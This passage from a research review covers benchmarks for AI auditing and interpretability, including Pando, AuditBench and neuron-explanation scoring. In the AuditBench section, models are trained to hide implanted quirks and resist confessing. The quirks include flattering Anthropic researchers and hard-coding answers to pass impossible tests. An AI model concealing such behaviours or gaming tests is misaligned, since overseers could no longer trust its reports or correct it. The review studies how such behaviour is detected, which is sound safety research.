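| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

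Asking the model for its reason was at least as good as any white-box tool when the model told the truth, and slightly worse than using no tool when it lied. The two gradient-based methods helped in every condition, by about three to five points where the model gave no reason or a false one. They estimate how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would react to a small change in its representation of each field. One of them, relevance patching, uses modified rules for passing that calculation back through the layers. Sparse autoencoder features, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate state into the words it would predict from that state, gave no reliable benefit.

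The difference seems to come from what the tools measure. For 80 of the car-buying models, Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score the importance of every field, then analysed why the scores varied. Whether the rule used a field explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores but only 2% in logit lens scores. The field's identity explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores, so a high score for "brand" mostly reflected which field it was rather than whether the rule used it. An agent looking for the rule needs to know which fields affect the decision, and the logit lens barely distinguished those fields from the others.

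Even relevance patching was much better at finding the fields in a rule than at finding the rule itself. When the rule used four fields and the model gave no reason for its answers, patching raised the agent's score for naming the right fields from 34 to 57 out of 100. But accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, because ten examples rarely show the thresholds at which a price or a mileage changes the answer.

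Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's stated reason, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new description and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

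where $I$ is the information that $W$ carries about $Y$ beyond what the other three carry. If $I$ is zero, the tool cannot help the best predictor. Otherwise the limit is loose. A gain of five points requires only $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ units of information (nats), and an even yes-or-no question contains 0.69.

GPT-5.1 isn't the best possible predictor, so a tool could also help it make better use of the examples it already has. A simple program that samples decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. That is about as good as the gradient method, without using the model's internals. The program is built on the assumption that the rule is a decision tree, which GPT-5.1 isn't told and an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know either. Still, using gradients helps no more than knowing what kind of rule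 to look for.

Every rule in Pando is planted, and Zhong and colleagues report no test on a behaviour that arose by itself. They argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model, but they don't claim that success on Pando guarantees success elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues defended InterpBench in much the same way. Both arguments share a weakness, since the way a behaviour is planted may itself make a tool fail.

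The success of gradients may also be hard to transfer. The answer to a Pando problem is a short list of input fields, and gradient attribution ranks input fields. An ordinary chatbot's input is not divided into ten labelled fields, and a habit such as flattering the user may not depend on any particular piece of the input.

### Models trained not to confess

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess to their implanted behaviours. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, and implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. For the transcript version, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the document version, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared.

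Many of these models confessed readily, so the researchers used adversarial training to make them confess less. A second language model provoked confessions, and a third rewrote the replies without the admission. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the rewritten replies, as examples to imitate. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples to avoid, and suppressed confessions better. Models trained on documents still confessed more than those trained on transcripts.

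The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target, and most configurations add one tool. It investigates each of the 56 models 16 times per configuration and gets ten guesses per run.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user messages or prefilling, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
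| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with prompts by a second model | 51.6% |
| User messages, with prompts by a second model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts by a second model | 58.0% |

Prefilling forces the target to begin its reply with chosen words. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format, and in the user-message method it writes what a user might say. Petri, an automated auditing tool, had already run scripted conversations with each target. Steering towards honesty, a white-box method, computes a direction from the difference between honest and deceptive answers and adds it to the target's activations.

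None of the five white-box configurations came close to the best black-box ones. On document-trained models with SFT, they averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript-trained models with SFT, they made almost no difference. With KTO, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all with SFT, which may partly explain the worse results under KTO.

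The type of model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. Text completion with a second model's prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to repeat that material when asked to continue a document, so much of this tool's success probably depends on how the researchers implanted the behaviour.

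Something similar happened with Contextual Optimism, a behaviour in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found it by chatting. When a second model's prompts led the target to write user messages, the target wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with SFT and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. The messages probably came from the training data. A habit that a model picked up gradually from a large, varied dataset might not leave such a concentrated trace.

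### Clues that the agent did not use

Running an agent hundreds of times is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested their tools with cheaper checks. In one, a language model that knew the implanted behaviour read each tool output and judged whether it would point an investigator towards that behaviour. Some tools that did well on such checks did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

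Part of the gap arises because the agent neglected its tools or used them poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Text completion reliably exposed the document-trained behaviours when a second model wrote the prompts, but the agent working alone succeeded on them in only about 15% of runs. When the agent used prefilling, it often forced the target to start with words the target would probably have chosen anyway.

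Tools can also lead the agent away from methods that were working. Using chat alone, it identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in only 37 with Petri's transcripts. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs they used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising successes from 17 runs to 41. Steering models towards honesty was more harmful, because they often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent spent its effort pursuing them.

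The remaining difficulty is forming the right guess. One target wrote code that passed impossible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never tried an impossible test. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

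The simpler checks cannot reveal this difficulty, because the model that judges the evidence has already been given the answer. "Programming problem format" looks like an obvious clue to someone who knows that the target hard-codes test answers, but anyone else would see it as one of many unremarkable features. Auditors of ordinary models have no judge with the answer, so the agent's success is a better guide to a tool's value. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools much better.

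They acknowledge that they don't know which of their four types of model best represents how hard future systems will be to audit. They recommend testing tools on many types. This is sensible, but it does not show that any of the types predicts results on behaviours nobody implanted.

AuditBench's existing results could offer a small test of this. AuditBench did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so some of the agent's "wrong" predictions may be true. Each tool configuration yields 8,960 predictions (56 models, 16 runs, ten predictions each), and the scoring ignores every one that doesn't match the implanted behaviour. Checking a sample of these against the original Llama would show how often the agent finds something real that nobody planted, and how often it reports something false.

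### Damage done while implanting a behaviour

Pando and AuditBench control what a model says about its behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examine how training a behaviour into a model affects the rest of the model. They reviewed 11 earlier projects on model organisms and found that all had measured the target behaviour but none had fully reported general chat ability. This matters because a model that has lost much of its ability to converse may be a poor stand-in for one that people would use.

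Their checks compare an organism with its base model, the model the researchers started from. The organism should show the implanted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should score about as well as the base model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which has a language model grade conversations.

The organism's outputs and activations should also look natural. To test the outputs, Wang and colleagues show a language model judge pairs of solutions to maths problems, one from each model, and ask it which model wrote a new solution. If the judge is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the naturalness score is $\min(2(1-d),\,1)$, so a judge that is right half the time gives the maximum score of 1. To test the activations, they subtract the base model's average internal state on ordinary web text from the organism's, translate the difference into words,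 and count how many of the words relate to the implanted behaviour.

They tested 80 car-buying organisms released by Zhong and colleagues, all from the group that gives no reasons. These organisms reached 85.7% of the base model's MT-Bench score, and the judge recognised their reasoning about 77% of the time, for a naturalness score of 46.7%. Pando had trained them to output a single word, which may also explain why they gave no reasons. In one example, an organism prompted with "because" wrote nothing. In such a case, the model is failing to converse more than it is withholding its reasons.

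Wang and colleagues also found damage in model organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had trained for *The Model Organism Lottery*. Two of these models each gave false cake-baking advice about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation while the other replied normally. For two models trained with synthetic documents about cakes, 22% to 25% of the words decoded from the activation difference were related to baking.

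### Merging back towards the base model

One remedy is to replace SFT, which trains only on replies to imitate, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 Pando organisms with DPO on the same rules, requiring the same 95% accuracy. The judge's success in recognising their reasoning fell to between 53% and 58%, and their knowledge and chat scores recovered.

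They also propose mixing the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-q)\, W_{\text{base}} + q\, W_{\text{trained}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

With $q = 0.8$, for example, a weight of 0.50 that training raised to 0.60 becomes 0.58. Wang and colleagues tested merging on Llama-3.1-8B models that they had trained to follow shortcuts in medical questions, such as recommending aggressive treatment for young patients. In one of these models, the biased answer appeared in 72% of trigger cases before merging and in about 75% at $q = 0.8$, but at $q = 0.6$ and below the bias fell under the researchers' threshold of 60%. As $q$ fell, the model's accuracy on other medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's.

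Merging gave only a small gain on average. Merged organisms had the best combined score on all three medical biases, but they beat unmerged DPO organisms by just 0.003 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benefit came from choosing DPO over SFT.

Merging also can't make an artificial change look like a natural one. Subtracting the base weights from both sides of the formula gives

$$W_{\text{merged}} - W_{\text{base}} = q\,\big(W_{\text{trained}} - W_{\text{base}}\big)$$

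so the pattern of changes is exactly the same and only its size shrinks. A method that compares the organism's weights with the base model's would find the same pattern at 80% strength.

### Pando with less damaged models

Wang and colleagues ran nine of Pando's methods on the original organisms and on their DPO versions, repeating each run five times. The repetition was necessary because results varied between runs. On one organism whose rule used three fields, five runs of the same relevance patching agent ranged in accuracy from 47% to 87% and proposed a different rule almost every time. Averaging over many organisms reduces this variation, but an auditor usually has only one model to examine.

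They then tested whether each tool improved most on the organisms that had recovered most. The logit lens's accuracy rose most where knowledge and chat scores had risen most, and together the four validation scores explained 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what tree depth explained. A weaker result for circuit tracing depended on a few organisms, and the other tools showed no relationship that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The analysis doesn't establish that the logit lens would have matched relevance patching on undamaged models. But part of its poor performance in Pando may come from how those models were trained, which weakens the argument that a tool that fails there would fail everywhere.

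The reanalysis also revealed a misleading correlation. Among the original organisms, every agent did better on models with higher knowledge and chat scores, including the agent that saw only ten examples and had no access to the model. The model's general ability can't have helped that agent. The correlation arose because some rules were simpler than others. Pando assigns the final answers at random, so some trees contain branches that make no difference, and for 10 of the 20 organisms with nominally two-field rules, a single field reproduced every decision in the sample. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training them in damages the model less. After Wang and colleagues controlled for this, the correlation disappeared. Their comparison of original and retrained organisms avoids the problem because each pair has the same rule.

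### More realistic is not always harder

Among 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that quirks were easier to find with the logit lens in organisms that more closely resembled their base model. The number of quirk-related words the logit lens displayed had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how close an organism's knowledge score was to the base model's, 0.61 with closeness in chat quality and 0.58 with closeness in the naturalness of its reasoning. Retraining one Pando organism raised its chat score from 71% to 92% of the base model's and the logit lens agent's accuracy from 56% to 76%.

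A plausible reason is that damage to a model's ability to produce sensible text also damages the intermediate states that the logit lens translates into text. But the evidence is thin, because there were only nineteen organisms and most of the correlation comes from DPO models being both more capable and more readable than SFT models. Some other effect of DPO could be responsible. The same organisms showed no such pattern when read with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

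Wang and colleagues examined 163 medical organisms with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that estimates how an intermediate state affects the final layer. Among models with a racial bias, the lens showed more bias-related words in those with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender or age bias, it showed fewer in those with better chat scores (correlations -0.40 and -0.49). So making an organism more like its base model can make its behaviour easier or harder to read, depending on the behaviour and probably on the tool.

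Whether the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning better predicted whether an agent would find it. When models chose the biased answer, their explanations cited the relevant patient trait 79% of the time for the racial bias, 44% for the gender bias and 9% for the age bias. The auditing agent's success at finding the biases followed the same order. White-box tools are meant to help when a model doesn't explain itself, but they helped the agent with the racial bias, which it could already find by asking, and steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias.

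Wang and colleagues told their agent that the model might or might not be biased, but all 163 models were biased, so these audits also can't show how often the agent would wrongly call an unbiased model biased.

The checks also don't establish that results will carry over to behaviours that nobody implanted. They treat closeness to the base model as a sign of realism, which the researchers acknowledge is only a proxy that someone could over-optimise. Ordinary training can change a great deal about a model at once, so a model that picks up a habit that way may also differ from its base model in other respects. Wang and colleagues chose medical shortcuts because a real medical model might plausibly absorb them from its training data. The most direct test would be to run the same agent on medical models that had absorbed such a shortcut from ordinary training, and see whether its success on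 the organisms that pass the checks predicts its success there better than its success on the damaged ones does.

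## Testing explanations of real neurons by prediction

An ordinary model has no answer key, so most researchers grade a description of a neuron by using it to make predictions. If "responds to words for objects that have a blade" is a good description, someone who has read only that description should be able to predict which words will activate the neuron. A grader can then compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations, whether or not anyone planted the neuron.

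Researchers can test predictions on both planted and trained neurons, so prediction could show whether an agent that does well on one kind also does well on the other. This requires a test that gives bad descriptions low scores, which several popular tests fail to do.

### Simulation scoring

The best-known version of this test comes from an OpenAI study, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). One language model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of it. A second model, the simulator, reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some texts without seeing the real values. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

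The words that the agent in the first section tried on the blade neuron included river, pan, pistol, needle, ice skate, saw, razor and knife. A simulator given the explanation "objects that have a blade" predicts high activations for the last four and low ones for the rest, and its predictions for the eight words have a correlation of 0.99 with the real activations. A simulator given "sharp things" also predicts a high activation for "needle", and the correlation drops to 0.78.

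Bills and colleagues also wrote a few "neuron puzzles", invented neurons with known explanations, to test whether their method could recover the explanations. They then had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only a little over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or more. A method that fails a puzzle has missed the known explanation, but a low score on a GPT-2 neuron could mean that the explanation is wrong, that the simulator misapplied a good one, or that no short explanation fits the neuron.

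### MAIA on planted and trained neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) tests MAIA, the MIT agent for image networks, with the same prediction test on synthetic and real neurons. The 85 synthetic neurons are built from two existing image models, one that finds the part of a picture matching a phrase and one that traces its outline. Each neuron's activation is the first model's confidence that the concept is in the picture. About half of the neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Some respond to either of two, such as fire or fur, and the rest respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

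The researchers took the concepts from 60,000 descriptions that people had written for neurons in seven trained networks. This is a better source than a list of invented topics, but it leaves out a lot. A concept could enter the set only if someone had described a neuron's behaviour in words and the image models could reliably find the concept in pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes neurons that detect edges or respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern in both flower petals and bicycle tyres. The synthetic neurons therefore resemble the trained neurons that are easiest to describe.

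They compared MAIA with MILAN, which describes a neuron from its top images without running experiments, and with eight human researchers who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. To score a description, GPT-4 reads it and writes prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones. For "intricate masks", the prompts might include a Venetian mask and a red bus. A neuron's three descriptions produce 42 prompts. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 then picks the seven prompts that fit best and the seven that fit worst. An image generator draws the pictures, and the team measures how strongly each one activates the neuron.

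The table shows the average activation on images that fit a neuron's explanation minus the average on images that don't, for 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of three trained networks. The averages weight each layer by the number of neurons sampled from it, because some of the published averages for DINO do not match its published per-layer results.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human researchers (a quarter of the neurons) |
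|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 2.69 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.30 |
| CLIP | 1.06 | 1.66 | 1.42 |

MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks, better than the human researchers on CLIP, and worse than them on the other two. Almost all of the difference in activation between images that fit a description and images that don't comes from a few layers. In ResNet-152, the last group of layers supplied 30 of the 100 neurons and about three-quarters of MAIA's total difference. In the first group after the input layer, average activation was 0.78 for MAIA's fitting images and 0.69 for its other images. The human researchers did worse there, with 0.46 for fitting images and 0.64 for the others. The researchers who ran the study deliberately sampled more neurons from later layers, which have more interpretable features.

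Crowd workers read a synthetic neuron's true label and two descriptions of the neuron, then chose the description that better matched the label. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the human researchers' in 53%. MAIA's descriptions also predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the human ones. Results on the synthetic neurons therefore correctly predicted that MAIA would beat MILAN on trained neurons, and roughly predicted that it would come close to human researchers. This is evidence of transfer, but only for the ranking of three methods.

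The experiments also don't show how many of MAIA's descriptions are right. Workers who choose the better of two descriptions may be choosing between two wrong ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues similarly say that the image test mainly compares labelling methods with each other. If all three descriptions miss what a neuron responds to, probably none of the 42 images will activate it strongly, and the test cannot show what the descriptions missed.

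The researchers also tested whether MAIA's judgements were useful. They trained a network to recognise four breeds of dog from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against one type of background, then tested it on pictures with different pairings. It got 73.1% right. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 got 83.7% right, compared with 75.7% for 22 neurons that a standard statistical method chose from the same data. Given a small set of balanced pictures, which MAIA never had, the statistical method reached 86.5%.

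Ordinary training produced the neurons in this experiment, but the makers of the dataset had planted the misleading backgrounds. MAIA's instructions didn't name the backgrounds as the problem, but they did define a "spurious" neuron, so the agent knew what kind of fault to look for.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a neuron responds only to pets, and researchers show it pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so it has perfect recall. The description "dog" fits only pictures that activate the neuron, so it has perfect precision. Both descriptions are wrong, and a grader who uses only one of these measures will miss one of the errors.

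Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use this example to introduce two sanity checks for measures of description quality. Both checks start with a list of the inputs that contain the concept that best fits a neuron. In the missing-labels check, they delete half the labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they add random labels until the list is twice as long, to imitate a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. They ran the checks on neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A measure passes if its score falls at least slightly for more than 90% of the neurons every time.

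Only five of the 18 measures passed. The table shows results for six measures on real neurons, and its last column comes from a separate test described below.

| Measure | Score fell after removing half the labels | Score fell after doubling the labels | Ranking of right descriptions over wrong ones (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1, which combines recall and precision | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
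| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

The last measure matters because Bills and colleagues used this kind of sampling for their simulation scores. Running a simulator on a whole dataset takes a lot of compute, so they took half of the texts from those that activate the neuron most and half at random. This sampling can hide that a description is too broad. Suppose the blade neuron responds equally to 100 of 50,000 sentences, and someone describes it as "responds to household objects", which fits those 100 and 900 others. Over all the sentences, the description has a correlation of only 0.31 with the neuron. If it is scored on 25 of the activating sentences and 25 random ones, there is a 64% chance that the random sentences include none of the 900, in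 which case the correlation is 1. If they include one, it is about 0.96.

The measure closest to MAIA's image test is the difference in mean activation, which has the opposite weakness. If a neuron responds to all dogs and an agent describes it as responding to black dogs, GPT-4 will write prompts for pictures of black dogs and of unrelated things such as buses and flowers. The black dogs will activate the neuron and the buses won't, so "black dogs" will score as well as "dogs". Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests that generate their inputs from a description tend to favour narrow descriptions, because nobody has labelled the other inputs that contain the concept.

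MAIA also makes this kind of mistake. In one case, Rott Shaham and colleagues report, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the dataset's pictures had, then stopped experimenting and submitted a description specific to that picture. This would probably not lower its score on the image test, and might raise it. Comparing MAIA's descriptions with human ones partly makes up for the problem, since some of the 42 prompts are written from the other descriptions, but a narrow description can still score highly if its own seven images activate the neuron.

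Both checks use artificial damage, such as randomly deleted labels. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels check with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", and got essentially the same results. They present the checks as a minimum standard. Correlation passes both, but in the second section's worked example it still gave 0.69 to a description that missed 140 of the 150 inputs that activated the neuron.

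### Neurons whose meaning is nearly known

The last column of the table comes from neurons that nobody planted but whose meaning is almost certain. The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each category, and training pushes the goldfish neuron to be high for pictures of goldfish and low for everything else. Oikarinen and colleagues paired every neuron of this kind with every category name in several image and language models. They tested how well each measure ranked the right pairs above the wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and guessing scores about 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Correlation over top and random inputs, which uses the same formula, scored 0.66.

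Output neurons are a useful compromise between planted and ordinary neurons, because training produced them and they can make the same kinds of errors as other trained components. The goldfish neuron, for example, may respond weakly to oranges or fail to respond to goldfish in murky water. Such errors may be one reason even the best measure sometimes ranks a wrong description above the right one.

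Output neurons are also unusual. Training rewards each one for matching a single concept that people have already named, while a neuron in the middle of the network gets no such reward. Output neurons are a harder test of a measure than hand-written functions, but they still cover only cases with a short correct description.

### A crowdsourced comparison

Correlation over all inputs is expensive when people have to provide the labels. In their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that labelling a whole set of test images for a single description would cost about $600 with three raters per image. They cut the cost by choosing images unevenly. A model called SigLIP, which matches pictures with text, guessed which images contained the concept, and the researchers mostly sampled images where both the guess and the neuron's activation were unusual. They then corrected for the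 uneven choice:

$$\rho \approx \frac{w_1 a_1 c_1 + w_2 a_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n a_n c_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of chosen images, $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is the raters' label. Both $a_i$ and $c_i$ are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight $w_i$ is the image's chance of being drawn at random divided by its chance under the researchers' sampling, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random counts a tenth as much. Top-and-random sampling also oversamples strongly activating inputs but omits this correction.

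The raters also made mistakes, with a 13% error rate on images with known labels. If a concept appears in only 50 of 50,000 images, that error rate would produce about 6,500 false labels. The researchers therefore combined two ratings per image with a prior probability that the concept was there. They tried two priors, a flat 1% and an estimate from SigLIP.

The study covered 100 neurons in a late layer of each of two image networks. The first two columns of results use the flat prior. The last column averages over both networks and both priors.

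| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations, one concept each | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

MAIA came third overall and last on ResNet-50. The average correlations have standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.02, so the last three methods are practically tied, but MAIA is clearly behind linear explanations. This is surprising, because each linear explanation was a single concept from a fixed list, while MAIA could run experiments and write free-form descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues think linear explanations did best because the method fits its concept to the whole range of a neuron's activations. The language-model methods concentrate on the strongest activations, and their quality varies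 more from neuron to neuron. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet neurons and 20 of the ViT neurons, so the researchers reran it on those.

The winning method, linear explanations, also had an advantage in this test. It learned its explanations from SigLIP's estimates of which images contain which concepts, and SigLIP also helped choose the images that the raters saw and supplied the prior in half of the results. With the flat prior, linear explanations still came first on both networks, so the shared use of SigLIP probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

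MAIA's average of 0.125 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. On the synthetic neurons, judges had slightly preferred the same agent's descriptions to those of human researchers. Both results can hold because human researchers might also have scored poorly in the crowdsourced test, and raters' errors account for part of the low figure. But MAIA's success on synthetic neurons, even when measured against people, did not establish how much of a trained neuron's behaviour it could describe.

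Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model methods to do better on sparse autoencoder features, because a description of a feature's strongest activations covers more of its behaviour. Since then, several groups have built agents for these features.

### Agents that explain sparse autoencoder features

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that starts with the ten texts that most activate a feature and writes four possible explanations. For each explanation, it writes a new text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, runs the text through the model, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. The researchers compared the agent's explanations with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that uses a language model to describe features in a single pass. Both methods used GPT-5.

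They graded the descriptions in two ways. For generative accuracy, a language model reads the description and writes sentences that should activate the feature. A sentence succeeds if it produces at least half of the highest activation found in the ten starting texts. Predictive accuracy is a form of simulation scoring, on texts that the agent did not see. Averaged over four layers in each of three language models, with ten features per layer, the results were:

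| Measure | Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |

SAGE nearly doubled the generative score and raised the predictive score by about a tenth. The generative test closely resembles the feedback SAGE gets while it works, since in both a language model writes text from an explanation and checks whether the feature responds. An agent that discards explanations that fail this check will naturally do well on a test that repeats it. The held-out predictions, a more independent measure, suggest a real but much smaller improvement.

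The large gain is at least partly real. Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and concluded that the feature responds to the ending of "can't". The broader description would fit the texts that activate the feature most strongly, so it can do well in a prediction test that relies on them, but it fails on a sentence with "won't". However, the generative test can't detect when a description is too narrow, so it would give a perfect score to an agent that described only one of a feature's two meanings.

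*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system called InterpAgent that uses the same measures to guide the agent and to grade it. For each feature, the agent writes a one-shot description and then up to four refined ones. Seven measures rank the descriptions, including whether a language model can use them to tell activating texts from others, and how far apart the feature's activations are on the two groups. The agent looks at the measures on which a description did worst and revises it accordingly. The researchers then count how often a refined description comes top in the same ranking:

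| Language model running the agent | One-shot description came top | A refined description came top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These figures look better than they are, because the one-shot description competes against four refined ones. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a refined one would come top 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%, Claude's is slightly better but based on 60 features, and GPT-4o mini's is much worse. The comparison doesn't show that refinement was useless either, because refined descriptions tend to resemble each other, and four near-copies would have less than an 80% chance of beating a different description. Comparing the one-shot description with only the agent's final choice, on texts that weren't used in the refinement, would be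 more informative.

Individual cases suggest that refinement can help. The one-shot description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent noticed that the texts were in French, and all four refined descriptions mention informal French. But for another feature, the refined descriptions ranked below the one-shot description, which was about medical research and itself ranked just below "coding snippets and equations". The agent reported that this feature had more than one meaning.

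A third system, DAFI, deals with some of the weaknesses of the generative test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have the agent describe what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. To grade the first part, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and closely related ones that should not. If $A$ is the share of the former that activate it and $B$ is the share of the latter that don't, the input score is

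$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

If an agent describes a dog feature as responding to black dogs, $B$ will be low because white dogs, a closely related case, also activate the feature. But the related cases come from the description too. If the blade neuron also responds to French surnames, a language model given the description "objects that have a blade" might generate "spoon" and "hammer" but is unlikely to generate "Dubois". The score is therefore more likely to detect a misplaced boundary than a missing second meaning.

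DAFI also gets its scores as feedback and revises its description for up to ten rounds. It stops when all its scores pass a threshold, and otherwise returns the best complete set it found. This can inflate the results even if the agent learns nothing from the feedback. Suppose a mediocre description has an independent 20% chance of passing by luck in each round. It would pass within ten rounds about 89% of the time. Real rounds aren't independent, but the example shows why a final test on fresh inputs is important.

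On 100 features of the small model Gemma-2-2B, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, against 78.3% for SAGE. SAGE's feedback doesn't include a boundary test like this one, so the comparison favours DAFI. Given basic instructions, Claude Code reached 94.0% on 25 features, but it used about 17 times as many tokens. DAFI also stores what it learned from revisions that passed its own tests. With these notes, the share of new features on which all three parts passed rose from 58% to 92%. Some of that increase must come from better investigation, and some may come from learning what passes the tests.

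Liu and colleagues checked the language model that judges the output descriptions and the connections. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with its pass decisions 87.1% and 80.4% of the time. Two researchers who rated the connections for 40 features, without seeing the scores, agreed with it in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. This is more checking than most such systems get. These checks test whether the judge grades consistently, but an agent can still raise its score by adapting to a consistent judge.

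Grading inputs and outputs separately showed that, among features with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% responded to one thing and promoted another. Simulation scoring would miss this difference. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute" or "lovely". An agent can therefore predict a feature's activations very well and still know little about its effect on the model.

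### Networks that have learned nothing

All of these tests rely on the assumption that an accurate description reveals something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this assumption by explaining features of randomised networks. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made several copies of each. In some copies, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In others, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training started.

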